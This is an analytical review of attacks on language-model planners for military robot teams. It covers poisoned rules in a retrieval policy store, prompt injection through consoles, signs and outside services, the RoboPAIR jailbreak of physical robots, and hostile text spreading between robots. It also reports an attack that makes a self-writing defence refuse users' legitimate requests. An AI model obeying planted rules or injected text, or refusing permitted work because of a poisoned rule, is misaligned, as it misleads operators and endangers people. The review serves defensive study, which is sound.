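Lee and colleagues describe four ways in which a member could abuse the arrangement. A member could query the shared model to extract other countries' secrets, or take the benefits while withholding its own data. It could also plant blind spots about a particular theatre or type of equipment, or feed in false information that spreads with each round of training. The blind spots and false information directly threaten a planner's rules, because they could change how the model interprets a genuine rule. Stolen secrets might help an attacker prepare.

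Lee and colleagues ran no experiments to show how likely these scenarios are. They call all four prompt injection, although they define the term as interference after a model enters service and contrast it with tampering with training data. The distinction matters to a defender because a filter on incoming messages would do nothing about a blind spot that an ally had trained into the model's weights.

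Better evidence comes from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Attackers who want to make a shared model generally less accurate usually need to control a large percentage of the participants. A compromised participant can carry out a targeted attack or plant a backdoor by sending updates aimed at a few chosen inputs, but most such backdoors fade if that participant stops taking part regularly. These two limits protect a military alliance less, because one member of a five-country project is already 20% of the participants and an ally would normally take part in every round.

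The server can try to identify and exclude malicious updates, but according to NIST a motivated adversary can get around these defences. Other measures reduce the danger somewhat but also reduce accuracy. NIST calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". It also considers poisoning difficult in the real world, because the attacker needs control over training. The real cases it lists involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders could submit. A policy store involves no training, but it too has to accept new material after it enters service.

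Allies can also expose one another to attack without sharing a model. If several national headquarters write to one policy store, an intruder only needs to break into the least secure one. The planner would also need to track which country's rules apply to which robot. Otherwise, a legitimate restriction that one government places on its own drones could stop everyone's drones, and the other partners might reasonably suspect an attack.

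### Tracing an attack through a whole robot

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) is the most complete published analysis of the path from input to movement. It models one ground robot, a nearby server that handles the robot's orders, and a language model that a commercial provider runs in the cloud. It draws trust boundaries around the server and the robot, then examines the six places where data crosses a boundary or passes between outside parties on the system's behalf: the operator's interface, the connection to the cloud model, an external camera, outside information services, the radio link to the robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings.

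At each crossing they applied STRIDE, a standard checklist named for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action because no reliable record of it exists), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Conventional hacking, tricks that fool image recognition, and prompt injection often turned up at the same crossing, although separate groups of specialists usually study them.

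Nagaraja and colleagues then traced three attacks through to unsafe movement. One begins with a hostile instruction at the operator's interface. The server adds it to the prompt, the cloud model returns an unsafe plan, and the server sends the commands to the robot. Nothing between the model and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe, so only a refusal by the model would stop the attack.

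In another attack, the attacker places words where the external camera will see them. Software turns the image into a written description of the scene, and the language model treats part of that description as an instruction. This can change the whole plan, whereas fooling the camera on an older robot might make the robot mistake a person for a post.

The remaining attack comes closest to a false rule of engagement. The cloud model queries an outside service while planning, and the service returns a false statement that site policy has suspended a safety limit. The provider and the service communicate directly, so the operator's server has no record of the exchange and cannot check the answer.

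The checkpoint planner runs its model locally, so it has no cloud connection through which this hidden exchange could take place. It also has a judge model, which would provide some resistance to a hostile instruction at the console, though not an independent check. An attack through the camera could work only if text from images reaches the prompt.

The analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues has a gap where it matters most for rules of engagement, in how the rules are stored and updated. They put the store of prompts and policies inside the server's trust boundary, where they assume that one administration controls everything, and none of their six boundary crossings is a channel through which a headquarters updates the rules. They also exclude multi-robot systems, as well as attackers who start with privileged access, tamper with the model's supply chain or have the capabilities of a nation-state.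 These limits are sensible for a study of one commercial robot, but they leave out many of the attackers a military force would worry about most.

They do recognise that a brief attack can have lasting effects. If hostile text from any of the three routes ends up in the system's memory or stored policies, the software includes it whenever it builds a prompt from them, and the attacker needs no further access. For example, text on a sign that a robot saw once could continue to affect the system as if it were a standing rule.

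Nagaraja and colleagues also found that no component of the system they modelled keeps signed, tamper-evident logs, so after an accident investigators couldn't trace the robot's movement to a particular instruction, plan or sensor reading. They based each attack route on attacks published by other researchers and didn't attack a robot themselves. Their analysis identifies where the system may be vulnerable but doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

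### Where the standard catalogues place these attacks

Security teams use shared catalogues so that they can describe an attack in the same terms. ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, lists techniques against AI systems, and each has a number. The NIST taxonomy has its own classes, and its 2025 edition covers prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, agents and supply-chain attacks, according to a presentation by NIST's Apostol Vassilev. Neither has a category for rules of engagement, but a reasonable match looks like this:

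| Attack on the planner | ATLAS technique | Nearest NIST class |
|---|---|---|
| False rule in the policy store | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Indirect prompt injection |
| False rule inside a genuine entry | False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | Indirect prompt injection |
| Hostile instruction at the console | Direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000) | Prompt injection |
| Text on a sign or in a report | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect prompt injection |
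| Instruction that the planner saves in its memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Attacks on agents |
| Backdoor from a supplier | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) |
| Tampered update from an ally | Poison Training Data, in part | Model poisoning (NISTAML.011 and .026) |

The closest match for policy poisoning is *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. It describes attackers placing malicious content in the data that a retrieval system indexes. The content may be false information or hidden instructions, so the entry overlaps with both policy poisoning and prompt injection. According to a related entry, *Retrieval Content Crafting*, the attacker has to get the text into the database, either by breaking in or by abusing the way the system takes in documents. Because a policy store could be attacked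 through its document intake, its update process should be protected as well as the database is.

*False RAG Entry Injection* describes a false document hidden inside an ordinary entry. The false document can evade monitoring, and nobody can delete it separately. It doesn't add an entry, so an administrator couldn't detect it by counting the rules.

These categories all cover text that an attacker adds. Deleting a genuine restriction or delaying an update falls under ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, which Nagaraja and colleagues use for altered messages. A defender who used only the AI catalogue could overlook a missing rule.

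The catalogues are also further along in naming attacks than in helping defenders stop them. D3FEND matches attacks with defences through artifacts such as files or databases, but it had not yet linked RAG poisoning to any of them. The initial scenarios in MITRE's work to help defenders rehearse attacks on AI systems included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots (MITRE, 2026).

NIST is drafting sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system. One set is for multiple agents that NIST describes as cooperating with limited human supervision. That description would fit Fury, which has models on each vehicle, better than the checkpoint team. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the multi-agent case as a proposed use case.

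### Honest mistakes

A false rule can arise without an enemy. In *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, a survey from the Air Force Institute of Technology, Yorkman and Reith distinguish a model's internal weaknesses from deliberate attacks. The weaknesses include contradictory information whose validity depends on context, and answers that are factually correct but depart from the organisation's guidelines. They recommend retrieval as a defence because it supplies the model with verified information, but for a planner this holds only if somebody has verified the policy store.

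Two genuine rules can conflict, such as the checkpoint's rules on gate coverage and low batteries. A robot with a low battery may have to return to base when it is the only one at the west gate. A human would send a replacement first. A planner that has retrieved only the battery rule may recall the robot and leave the gate unwatched, with much the same result as a poisoned rule.

Wording is another source of error. Huang and colleagues report that robots controlled by language models can respond differently to commands that mean the same thing, such as requests to pick up a ball and to grab it. They tested commands, not stored rules, but both reach the model as text. An officer who tidies a rule's wording may therefore change what the robots do without meaning to, and an officer who reads both versions would see no difference in meaning.

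Protections against tampering would not detect such mistakes, because the author was allowed to write the rule, any signature on it is valid, and the log records a routine update. To find them, someone has to run the converted rule on sample orders before it goes into service and compare the resulting plans with what the commander meant.

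## How can one false rule reach the planner on most missions?

The checkpoint planner's retriever selects the three rules whose text it scores as most similar to the operator's order, so a false rule reaches the prompt whenever it outscores the third-best genuine rule. In July 2026, Solanki and colleagues added one false rule to a store of 60 genuine ones, and it reached the prompt on 17 of 20 orders. They did not score what the planner then told the robots to do, so their experiment is weak evidence of how often a false rule would change a mission.

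### The July experiment

For these tests, Solanki and colleagues doubled the size of the April policy store. It held 20 workflow rules, 20 rules of engagement and 20 capability rules. The planner was Llama 3.2, a small open model running on a local computer. It commanded three drones, two ground vehicles and one ground robot around a five-gate checkpoint in the robot simulator Gazebo.

The attacker can add rules but can't see the operator's orders, so they have to write the false rule before knowing what the operator will ask for. Solanki and colleagues call an attack that works under this restriction "query-agnostic". A query is the text that the retriever compares with the store.

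They wrote 20 test orders, ranging from securing every gate to having the ground robot challenge people on foot. They ran all 20 at nine levels of poisoning, from one false rule to 20, and repeated each level three times. They switched off the paper's proposed detector while measuring the attack.

The orders are less varied than that range suggests. Nineteen of the 20 mention a gate, and the other tells all units to stay where they are. Their embeddings are probably close together, so a text that resembles one order is likely to resemble most of the others. A store that also served convoys, medical evacuation and air defence would receive more varied orders, and one false rule might then reach the planner on a smaller share of them.

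Three of the orders also name a northwest gate, which isn't among the five gates the paper lists as active. This doesn't affect a retrieval score, but it would matter if someone scored the resulting plans, because a planner might reasonably refuse to send a robot to a gate that doesn't exist.

### Similarity is not authority

Write q for the order, r for a rule, K for the whole policy store and e for an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers scaled to length 1. The July retriever scores every rule by cosine similarity:

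sim(q, r) = e_q · e_r

This is the same calculation as in the earlier east-gate example. The set of rules that goes into the prompt is

C(q) = the k rules r in K with the highest sim(q, r), where k = 3.

The formula has no term for who issued a rule, when it took effect or whether a later message cancelled it. A forged rule therefore gets the same score as a genuine one with the same wording, and a superseded rule gets nearly the same score as a current version that differs from it by one word.

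Solanki and colleagues publish the scores for the order to secure all the gates, with one false rule in the store:

| Rank | Rule | Similarity to the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False rule about where to post the robots | 0.8436 |
| 2 | Genuine rule: keep at least one robot at each gate | 0.8315 |
| 3 | Genuine rule: after an incident at one gate, check that the others are covered | 0.8215 |

The false rule ranked first by 0.0121. Its arrow lies about 32.5 degrees from the order's, and the best genuine rule's lies about 33.7 degrees away, a difference of little more than one degree. The false rule could have entered the prompt without ranking first, because it only had to beat the genuine rule that would otherwise have been third. The paper doesn't give that rule's score, but it can't be higher than 0.8215, so the false rule had a margin of at least 0.0221.

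The published example does not show which genuine rule dropped out of the prompt. It could have been irrelevant to the order, or it could have been the most important restriction.

In the other published example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate. The top score, 0.8521, went to a rule requiring robots to respond to operators within ten seconds, which is of little help in deciding what to do about a vehicle. A rule on identifying unknown vehicles came second (0.8390), and the false rule came third (0.8310). All six published scores fall between 0.82 and 0.86. When genuine rules score this close together and their ranking is already somewhat arbitrary, a false rule doesn't have to be an especially good match to reach the planner.

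### What 17 out of 20 can support

Only one of the 61 rules in the store (1.6%) was false, but it reached the prompt for 17 of the 20 orders (85%). Each prompt has places for three rules, so 20 orders fill 60 places, and without an attack each of the 60 genuine rules would appear once on average. Some genuine rules, such as the one on gate coverage, probably appear often too. Solanki and colleagues don't report how often each rule reached the prompt, so it's hard to say how far the false rule stands out from a genuine rule that appears often.

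As the attacker added more false rules to the store, the average number in the prompt rose, then levelled off at about 2.65 of the three places. It reached that level with five false rules in a store of 65 (7.7%). Increasing the number to as many as 20 made little further difference because false rules already filled almost all the places.

This second result may be the more worrying one. An average of 2.65 over 20 orders means that false rules took about 53 of the 60 places, leaving seven for genuine rules. At most seven orders could therefore have had a genuine rule in the prompt, and at least 13 had none. Even a planner that recognised and ignored every false rule would have planned those 13 or more missions without any genuine rules.

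Twenty orders leave a lot of uncertainty about the 85%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample, and Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, use it for similar measurements. With p = 0.85, n = 20 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.946 ± 0.184) / 1.192,

or about 64% to 95%. Even the lower end is bad news for a defender, since it would still mean a false rule in the prompt on most missions.

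Running the 20 orders three times doesn't narrow this range much, if at all. Retrieval is a fixed calculation, so the same order and the same store should return the same three rules each time, and the three runs don't amount to 60 independent observations. The range is also valid only if the orders are a random sample of what operators would ask, but the researchers who designed the attack wrote them. The 85% appears to describe one particular false rule, and another attacker's rule might do better or worse.

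Solanki and colleagues call their attack "fully query-agnostic", which is too strong for a rule that missed three of 20 orders. They point out that an attacker who knew the orders in advance could exceed that 85% success rate.

### Earlier retrieval poisoning

Researchers had been getting retrievers to return false documents for several years before the July experiment. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) reported that up to 500 inserted passages, less than 0.02% of a collection, misled even the more resistant retrievers more than half the time. Retrievers also returned the same passages for questions the attacker had never seen, in collections on other subjects. Poisoning without knowing the query therefore predates the July paper. Solanki and colleagues add a test on a small store of military rules.

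In the best-known attack, *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose 100 factual questions from each of three collections, picked a wrong answer to each question, and inserted five false texts per question. In one collection, which held 2.68 million texts, the language model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. But their retriever supplied five texts at a time, so the false ones could fill the whole prompt.

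*HijackRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported success rates above 90% for a related attack. The July paper cites it as proof that a single false document is enough, but Zhang and colleagues also inserted five per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is the study that limited the attacker to one false text per question.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 100 unrelated questions in each collection, and the system never retrieved their texts. A defender who didn't ask the targeted questions would therefore see nothing wrong. The false rule in the July store, however, was meant to be retrieved for every query. That makes it more dangerous to a checkpoint with unpredictable orders. It may also be easier to notice, because an administrator who logged retrieved rules would see the same one nearly every time.

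No independent replication of the July experiment appears to be public, but two studies from this autumn make its retrieval result more plausible. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, removed the copy of the target question from each of the false passages that Zou and colleagues had released. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages, so most of them did not need an exact copy of the question to be retrieved.

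Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, varied how much of the query the attacker knew. They used 623 queries about science and medicine, with five false documents for each query and room for ten documents in the prompt. On the longer science queries, an attacker who knew two of the significant words, about a fifth of them, got at least one false document into the top ten 39.5% of the time. Knowing four words raised this to 89.5%. Orders at a checkpoint reuse a small vocabulary, so an outsider could guess that many words without seeing any orders.

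Word matching may not protect the planner. The April version ranked rules by overlap of wording instead of by embeddings, and nobody has published a test of the July attack against it. But Sung and colleagues tested a standard word-matching retriever, and when the attacker knew the whole query, the retriever returned false documents for every science query and 88% of the medical ones.

These studies also suggest that the percentage of the store that is false, such as one rule in 61, is a poor measure of danger. The number of texts competing for the same few places in the prompt matters more. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) got one false document out of about 2.68 million into the prompt almost every time, because it was aimed at a known question. A small store does help the defender, because one officer can read all 61 rules in an afternoon.

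### From a corrupted prompt to a corrupted decision

Solanki and colleagues count a mission as a failure if the planner's prompt contained any false rule. They call the absence of false rules "context integrity". The judge model determines the result by comparing each rule in the prompt with a clean copy of the store. A mission therefore counts as a failure even if the planner ignored the false rule and posted every robot sensibly.

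The metric is clear, and anyone with the rules and the embedding model can reproduce it. The paper contains no count of corrupted decisions, although its abstract makes the stronger claim that a minimal compromise is "sufficient to corrupt mission decisions". Neither published example includes the model's plan, so readers can't tell where the robots went even for those two orders.

The experiment does not measure how a planner behaves when someone has altered its permission to shoot. The false rule in the examples is about posting robots, and none of the 20 orders requires a robot to use force. The paper describes false rules of engagement, including one that loosens the conditions for engaging a vehicle and another that applies when the team loses contact with its commander, but it presents them only as illustrations, without results.

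An attacker's passage must both reach the prompt and get the model to follow it, two separate conditions that Zou and colleagues made explicit in 2024. They tested the 2023 method alongside their own. Its passages took 99% of the available places, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time, because the passages were strings of random characters with no answer in them. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap with a weakened version of their attack, which took 99% of the places and succeeded on 23% of questions.

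A false rule in plain English is a more serious threat than random characters, and Korn's experiment is a better guide to it. He took 921 factual questions, inserted one persuasive false document for each, and ran the same language model in four system designs. All four retrieved the false document almost every time. Among questions that the system answered correctly without the attack, the simplest design, which retrieves ten passages once and then answers, gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time. An agent that could search again did so 43.8% of the time. A design that worked through about 2,600 passages in pieces did so least often, at 24.4%, although Korn acknowledges that the amount of genuine text may explain part of this.

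| Test | False text in the prompt | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, the 2023 method | 99% of places | 1% of answers |
| Zhang and colleagues, weakened attack | 99% of places | 23% of answers |
| Korn, most resistant design | About 100% of questions | 24.4% of answers |
| Korn, simplest design | About 100% of questions | 81.9% of answers |
| Zou and colleagues, full attack | 96% of places | 97% of answers |
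| Solanki and colleagues, one false rule | 85% of orders | Not measured |

If the checkpoint planner obeyed false rules at the rates Korn found, one false rule would change between 21% (0.85 × 0.244) and 70% (0.85 × 0.819) of its missions. This is a rough illustration, because answering trivia questions and assigning robots are different tasks. However, the planner's design looks most like the simplest one Korn tested, because it retrieves once and then plans. It also reads only three retrieved entries, so one false rule is a third of what it reads, compared with a tenth in Korn's test.

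There is reason to expect a planner to be easier to mislead than a question-answering system. A model can compare a false claim about a famous person with what it learned in training, but its training didn't cover where a particular checkpoint's robots should be on a given morning, so it can't check a rule about that in the same way.

However, the planner's prompt usually contains something that contradicts the false rule. In the published example, the genuine rule on keeping a robot at each gate was right next to it. In April, Solanki and colleagues credited this genuine rule with stopping the planner from sending every robot to the east gate. If it is as strong as they said, it might also have stopped the planner from following the false rule. The operator's order to secure all the gates also conflicts with the false rule.

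It is hard to predict which text the planner will follow in such a conflict. In the published example, the genuine rules carry priority labels, high for gate coverage and medium for the check after an incident, but the planner may not follow those labels. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, told models explicitly which instructions took precedence. No model kept even two levels of priority in the right order in at least 95% of its usable replies. Some models followed a policy noticeably more often when it came after the competing instruction, so a false rule's position among the three rules might change its influence. Few replies mentioned the conflict, so an operator reading the planner's stated reason might get no warning.

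Scoring these attacks is also difficult. Dahal and Xiong reran PoisonedRAG with one false passage among the five retrieved, using an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family as the July planner. Of 100 answers, 60 contained the attacker's answer, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it. Some of the rest mentioned the false claim to question it, and nine were too unclear to classify. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsement rose from 35% to 61%. A planner gives a reason along with its tasks, and it could cite the false rule in the reason but still assign the robots correctly, so the score should depend on the tasks.

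Tests on systems that take actions show losses between retrieval and action too. *AgentPoison* (2024) reports a success rate for each stage: 81.2% for retrieving the poisoned entry, 59.4% for producing the attacker's chosen action, and 62.6% for such actions having the intended effect. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted false memories in AI agents and tracked whether they changed what the agents did. The whole attack succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model, when the later request was closely related to the false memory, but never more than 5% of the time when it was only distantly related. If planners behave the same way, the July false rule might change an order about gate coverage far more often than an order to send one drone on a sweep, even though it could reach the prompt for both.

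The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. For each of the 20 orders, someone would run the planner once with only genuine rules and once with the false rule present, then compare where the robots go. The run without the false rule is necessary because one order already asks for all available units at the east gate, so the planner might empty the other gates even without the false rule. A third run should replace the false rule with a harmless one in the same place. If the plan still goes wrong, the cause is the loss of the genuine rule that was displaced.

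A language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so each version needs several runs. Running three versions of each of 20 orders ten times makes 600 missions. Timing figures in the July paper imply that a mission took at least 17.5 seconds. At about that speed, the whole test would take roughly three hours on one computer.

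## What do corrupted instructions change in a team's behaviour?

In simulators, false text has sent robots out of their assigned zones, stopped them working and led them to hand over cargo without valid approval. It has also spread to teammates that the attacker never reached. No published test appears to show a false rule of engagement making a planner use force that it should have withheld. The possible effects on the checkpoint team fall into five groups, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

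| Effect | Example at the checkpoint | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the wrong place | A false rule sends every robot to the north gate and leaves the other gates open | Measured in simulators, using false messages instead of false rules |
| Force permitted too widely | A false rule drops the need for sensors to confirm hostile intent, and a delivery truck becomes a target | Argued only |
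| Force or movement forbidden when needed | A false rule forbids blocking the west road, and a hostile truck drives through | Refusals measured in office software; stalled robots measured in a household simulator |
| Altered behaviour when communications fail | The radio link drops, and a false rule tells the team to treat moving vehicles as hostile | Argued only |
| Approval attributed to the wrong person | A robot reports that the duty officer has cleared a vehicle, but nobody has | Measured in a simulator for cargo handovers between robots, not for officers' approvals |

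The false rules in the July experiment all required the team to gather at a single gate. Solanki and colleagues didn't score the resulting plans, so even this effect hasn't been measured for a planner that reads a policy store.

The harm a false lost-communications rule could do depends on which link fails. If the commander loses contact with the command post, the planner can still send tasks, and the rule could take effect at the next vehicle alert. If the planner loses contact with the robots, it can't send tasks, so the rule matters only on vehicles that carry their own language models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes turning military orders into enforceable software clauses, takes the opposite approach to the false rule. In its fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone that is out of contact loses its authority at limits set in the mission plan. The proposal leaves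 lethal weapons to a later paper. Still, a reviewer could reasonably be suspicious of any rule that gives robots more freedom to use force when nobody can reach them.

A false approval can do harm even when every stored rule is genuine, and inspecting the policy store would not reveal it. For example, if a rule lets vehicles pass once the duty officer clears them, a planner that receives a false clearance may apply the rule correctly and let through a vehicle the officer never cleared.

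### RoboPAIR and what came after it

RoboPAIR, a program that automates jailbreaks, was an early demonstration on physical robots. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), by Alexander Robey and colleagues, describes how one language model keeps revising a request until the robot's model accepts it, while another scores the attempts. According to Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, RoboPAIR took only days to reach a 100% success rate against a Unitree robot dog, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a self-driving simulator. The researchers could only send prompts to the dog and read its replies.

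In RoboPAIR, the attacker is the person talking to the robot. Later researchers have studied attacks where the operator is honest and the hostile text comes from somewhere else, such as a sign or a teammate's message. They have also moved from single robots to teams, and they count the actions robots carry out as well as the requests models accept.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues criticise RoboPAIR and similar methods as expensive to run and dependent on considerable access to the target. The criticism about access doesn't fit the attack on the robot dog well, although RoboPAIR did have a list of the commands each robot accepted. Attackers in the later household tests needed less access. They used fixed text in ordinary language without knowing how the planner's prompt was laid out.

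### Spread through a shared prompt

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports those household tests. In 252 trials, up to three simulated robots did kitchen jobs, such as putting food in a fridge. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, planned for the whole team. The attacker could add text to the order or to a robot's observations, and tried to make the robots either break two objects or carry out the four steps needed to shut a knife in a microwave.

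In 55% of 80 trials with one robot, the attack worked and the robot did not finish its proper job. In another 12.5%, the attack worked but the robot still finished its job, and in 25% the attack failed but the job was left unfinished. The robot resisted the attack and finished its job in only 7.5% of trials.

The 55% that Nagaraja and colleagues call "full hijack" must include partial successes. If the attack had fully worked in all of the 67.5% of trials they count as successes, the robots would have completed at least 67.5% of the attacker's steps on average, but the reported figures imply about 39%. The robot also failed the same job in 30% of trials with no attack, so the attacker didn't cause every unfinished job.

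Sabotage that required more steps was harder to achieve. When the hostile text arrived in the robot's observations, the robot completed on average 63% of the two-step sabotage goal but only 15% of the four-step one. An instruction to gather at one gate takes few steps, so this difficulty would do little to protect a checkpoint.

The most important finding for a military team is that hostile text shown to one robot can lead its teammates to act harmfully. When the text appeared only in the observations of a robot called Alice, its teammate Bob carried out at least one harmful action in all five trials, although Bob's own observations were clean. In a repeat of the test, Bob did so in three of five trials, making the combined result eight out of ten (95% Wilson interval about 49% to 94%). In a team of three, targeting Alice led Bob to act harmfully in three of five trials and Charlie in three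 of five. Targeting whichever robot came last in the prompt never led a teammate to act harmfully.

The effect of hostile text spreads between robots because the software puts all their observations into one prompt and has the model choose all their next actions together. A language model reads the whole prompt before it writes any of its answer, so Nagaraja and colleagues can't be right about why the effect spreads only from Alice to Bob. They say the model has already chosen Alice's action when it reaches the text aimed at Bob. The model may instead tend to assign extra work to robots listed later. When both robots' observations contained the hostile text, Bob carried out three times as many harmful actions as Alice. The paper reports no test with the order of the robots swapped, so its advice to list the least trusted robot last has little support.

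When the attacker targeted only the robot Alice, it averaged 0.6 harmful actions per trial and its teammate Bob averaged 2.0, so an investigator could easily blame the wrong robot. In 13 of the 30 attacked team trials, the robots carried out harmful actions and also finished their assigned job. A commander who checked only whether the mission had succeeded would have missed the harmful actions in those trials.

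Giving each robot its own prompt for choosing actions cut Bob's involvement from three of five trials to none, but Alice still obeyed the hostile text. One of twelve more elaborate messages got around this separation through the team's shared memory and made Bob act harmfully in one of five trials.

Separate prompts would probably not protect the checkpoint from a false rule, because a rule that applies to the whole team would go into every robot's prompt. In the test closest to this case, both robots received the hostile text, and Bob acted on it in every trial, whether the prompts were shared or separate.

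### Spread through messages between robots

If each robot has its own language model, it has to accept or reject what the others report. In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the survey, tested the effect of one robot passing on a false claim, for example that an area is clear. The five simulated tasks were a warehouse patrol, a patrol with drones, hospital work with protected areas, a hazardous-cargo escort, and handing items to the right carrier. Teams had three to nine robots, running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o or Qwen3-235B.

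In some trials, the attacker was an outsider who could only talk to one robot. In others, the attacker controlled one robot and sent messages as a member of the team.

On the warehouse patrol, an insider controlling one of six robots got all five others to leave their zones in every trial with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3. With GPT-4o, an average of 2.8 of the five left. An outsider caused an average of more than five of six possible violations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3, but only 1.6 with GPT-4o. All these models had safety instructions in their prompts, and when the researchers removed them, the outsider's average with GPT-4o rose to all six.

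The number of violations also depended on how the team was organised. On the patrol with drones, an outsider caused an average of 7.9 out of nine possible violations when the robots discussed a central planner's proposal among themselves. The average was 1.3 when the robots sent feedback to the planner and it revised the plan. Huang and colleagues also conclude that teams with no central planner are the most exposed, but they tested those teams on different tasks, so that comparison is much weaker.

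The paper's abstract reports that an attack on the feedback design triggered 88.3% of the possible unsafe actions. That figure matches the result for the handover task with GPT-3.5-Turbo and no safety instructions. With GPT-4o and the safety instructions, the same attack triggered about 2%.

The group's earlier paper, *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), found that such a failure is hard to detect from the behaviour of individual robots. A team can also break a rule that no single robot breaks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a planted note that leads an uncompromised planner to divide a prohibited task among several robots.

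Huang and colleagues attached a warning to each claim that lacked supporting evidence, but still delivered the message. This cut the share of trials with a violation from 70.0% to 36.6%, averaged over six combinations of task and attacker, though they tested it only on Qwen3. Knowing who sent a message wasn't enough, because an honest robot could repeat an outsider's claim and a compromised robot could send one under its own name.

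These results don't cover teams in which one central model assigns every task and the robots don't communicate with each other, which is how the checkpoint planner works. The results are more relevant to a system such as Fury, which has language models on its vehicles, though Scout AI hasn't said how much information those models exchange.

### A lasting rule from one attack

Some software agents write their own security rules after an attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) showed that one attack can make such an agent too strict. The agents in the study worked in a simulated office chat service, not on robots.

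The attack begins with hidden text instructing the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. If the agent obeys, its defence software recognises the harm and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The rule should forbid membership changes that originate in untrusted text, but sometimes it forbids all membership changes, and the agent starts refusing its own users' requests for them.

In ten test rounds with a Nemotron model, a single attack cut success on legitimate membership requests from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50 (36%). The success rate was 52% in a second batch of ten rounds, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but every poisoned round in the main test included at least one wrongful refusal. The attack didn't affect unrelated tasks, and further attacks didn't broaden the rule.

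The rule also stayed in the agent's memory. After a period of ordinary use, its success rate on legitimate requests recovered to roughly 60–65%, but the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

All of this depends on the agent obeying the hidden text. Nemotron did so in 15 of 16 screening trials and gpt-oss-120b in 13 of 16. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, both current models, never did in 16 trials each, so the defence had no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang report the same for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but their table leaves that model's screening results blank and cites a separate banking test in which none of 16 attacks worked.

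Five methods of corrupting the defence more directly, including forging records and flooding its memory, all failed. It was easier to make the defence too strict than to make it let attacks through. The defence could even become too strict without an attacker, because the software sometimes judged legitimate actions harmful and could write rules against them.

Two repairs helped. Showing the software a similar but legitimate request while it wrote the rule raised Nemotron's success from 52% to 82%, and testing each new rule on legitimate requests before saving it raised success to 88%. For gpt-oss-120b, the first repair worked better, raising success from 44% after poisoning to 72%, compared with 60% for the second. Some refusals continued even when the rule contained the right exception, so correcting the text doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it correctly.

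The checkpoint planner as published doesn't write its own rules, so this attack wouldn't work on it. The attack would become possible if a force added software that learned new restrictions from each incident.

### When refusal is the failure

A planner's refusal can let the situation at a checkpoint get worse, whereas a chatbot's refusal usually leaves things as they were. If a hostile truck is heading for the west gate and the planner refuses to send the ground vehicle to block the road, the truck gets through. The refusal may also keep a commander from meeting the obligation to defend the unit.

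An enemy may find it easier to insert a false restriction unnoticed than a false permission. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them, so a restriction that seems to come from a junior headquarters looks normal. A new permission should at least make someone ask who granted it.

A refusal is better than robots quietly going to the wrong gate, because the operator sees the refusal immediately and can take manual control if there is time. But finding which of 60 rules caused it would take much longer than the few seconds a vehicle can take to reach a barrier.

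Counting refusals is not enough to tell whether a planner is safe, because many refusals are correct. Noor and Jiang's poisoned defence blocked all 60 attacks in their test, so it would have looked perfect if they had measured only blocked attacks.

### Military teams and current models

None of these percentages is an estimate for a fielded team. The household simulator allowed almost every harmful action the model attempted, whereas a military robot's conventional controllers might block some of them. In the household tests, the hostile text also went directly into the software, so no camera could misread it. However, the simulator let a robot slice an egg it had already smashed, which made some sabotage look less damaging than it would be in a real kitchen.

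The way attacks spread is more likely to carry over to the checkpoint planner than the rates are. When a planner reads information about the whole team in one prompt, as the checkpoint planner does, text about one robot can affect the others. But the checkpoint robots have different jobs, and a drone that can only observe can't take over every harmful task.

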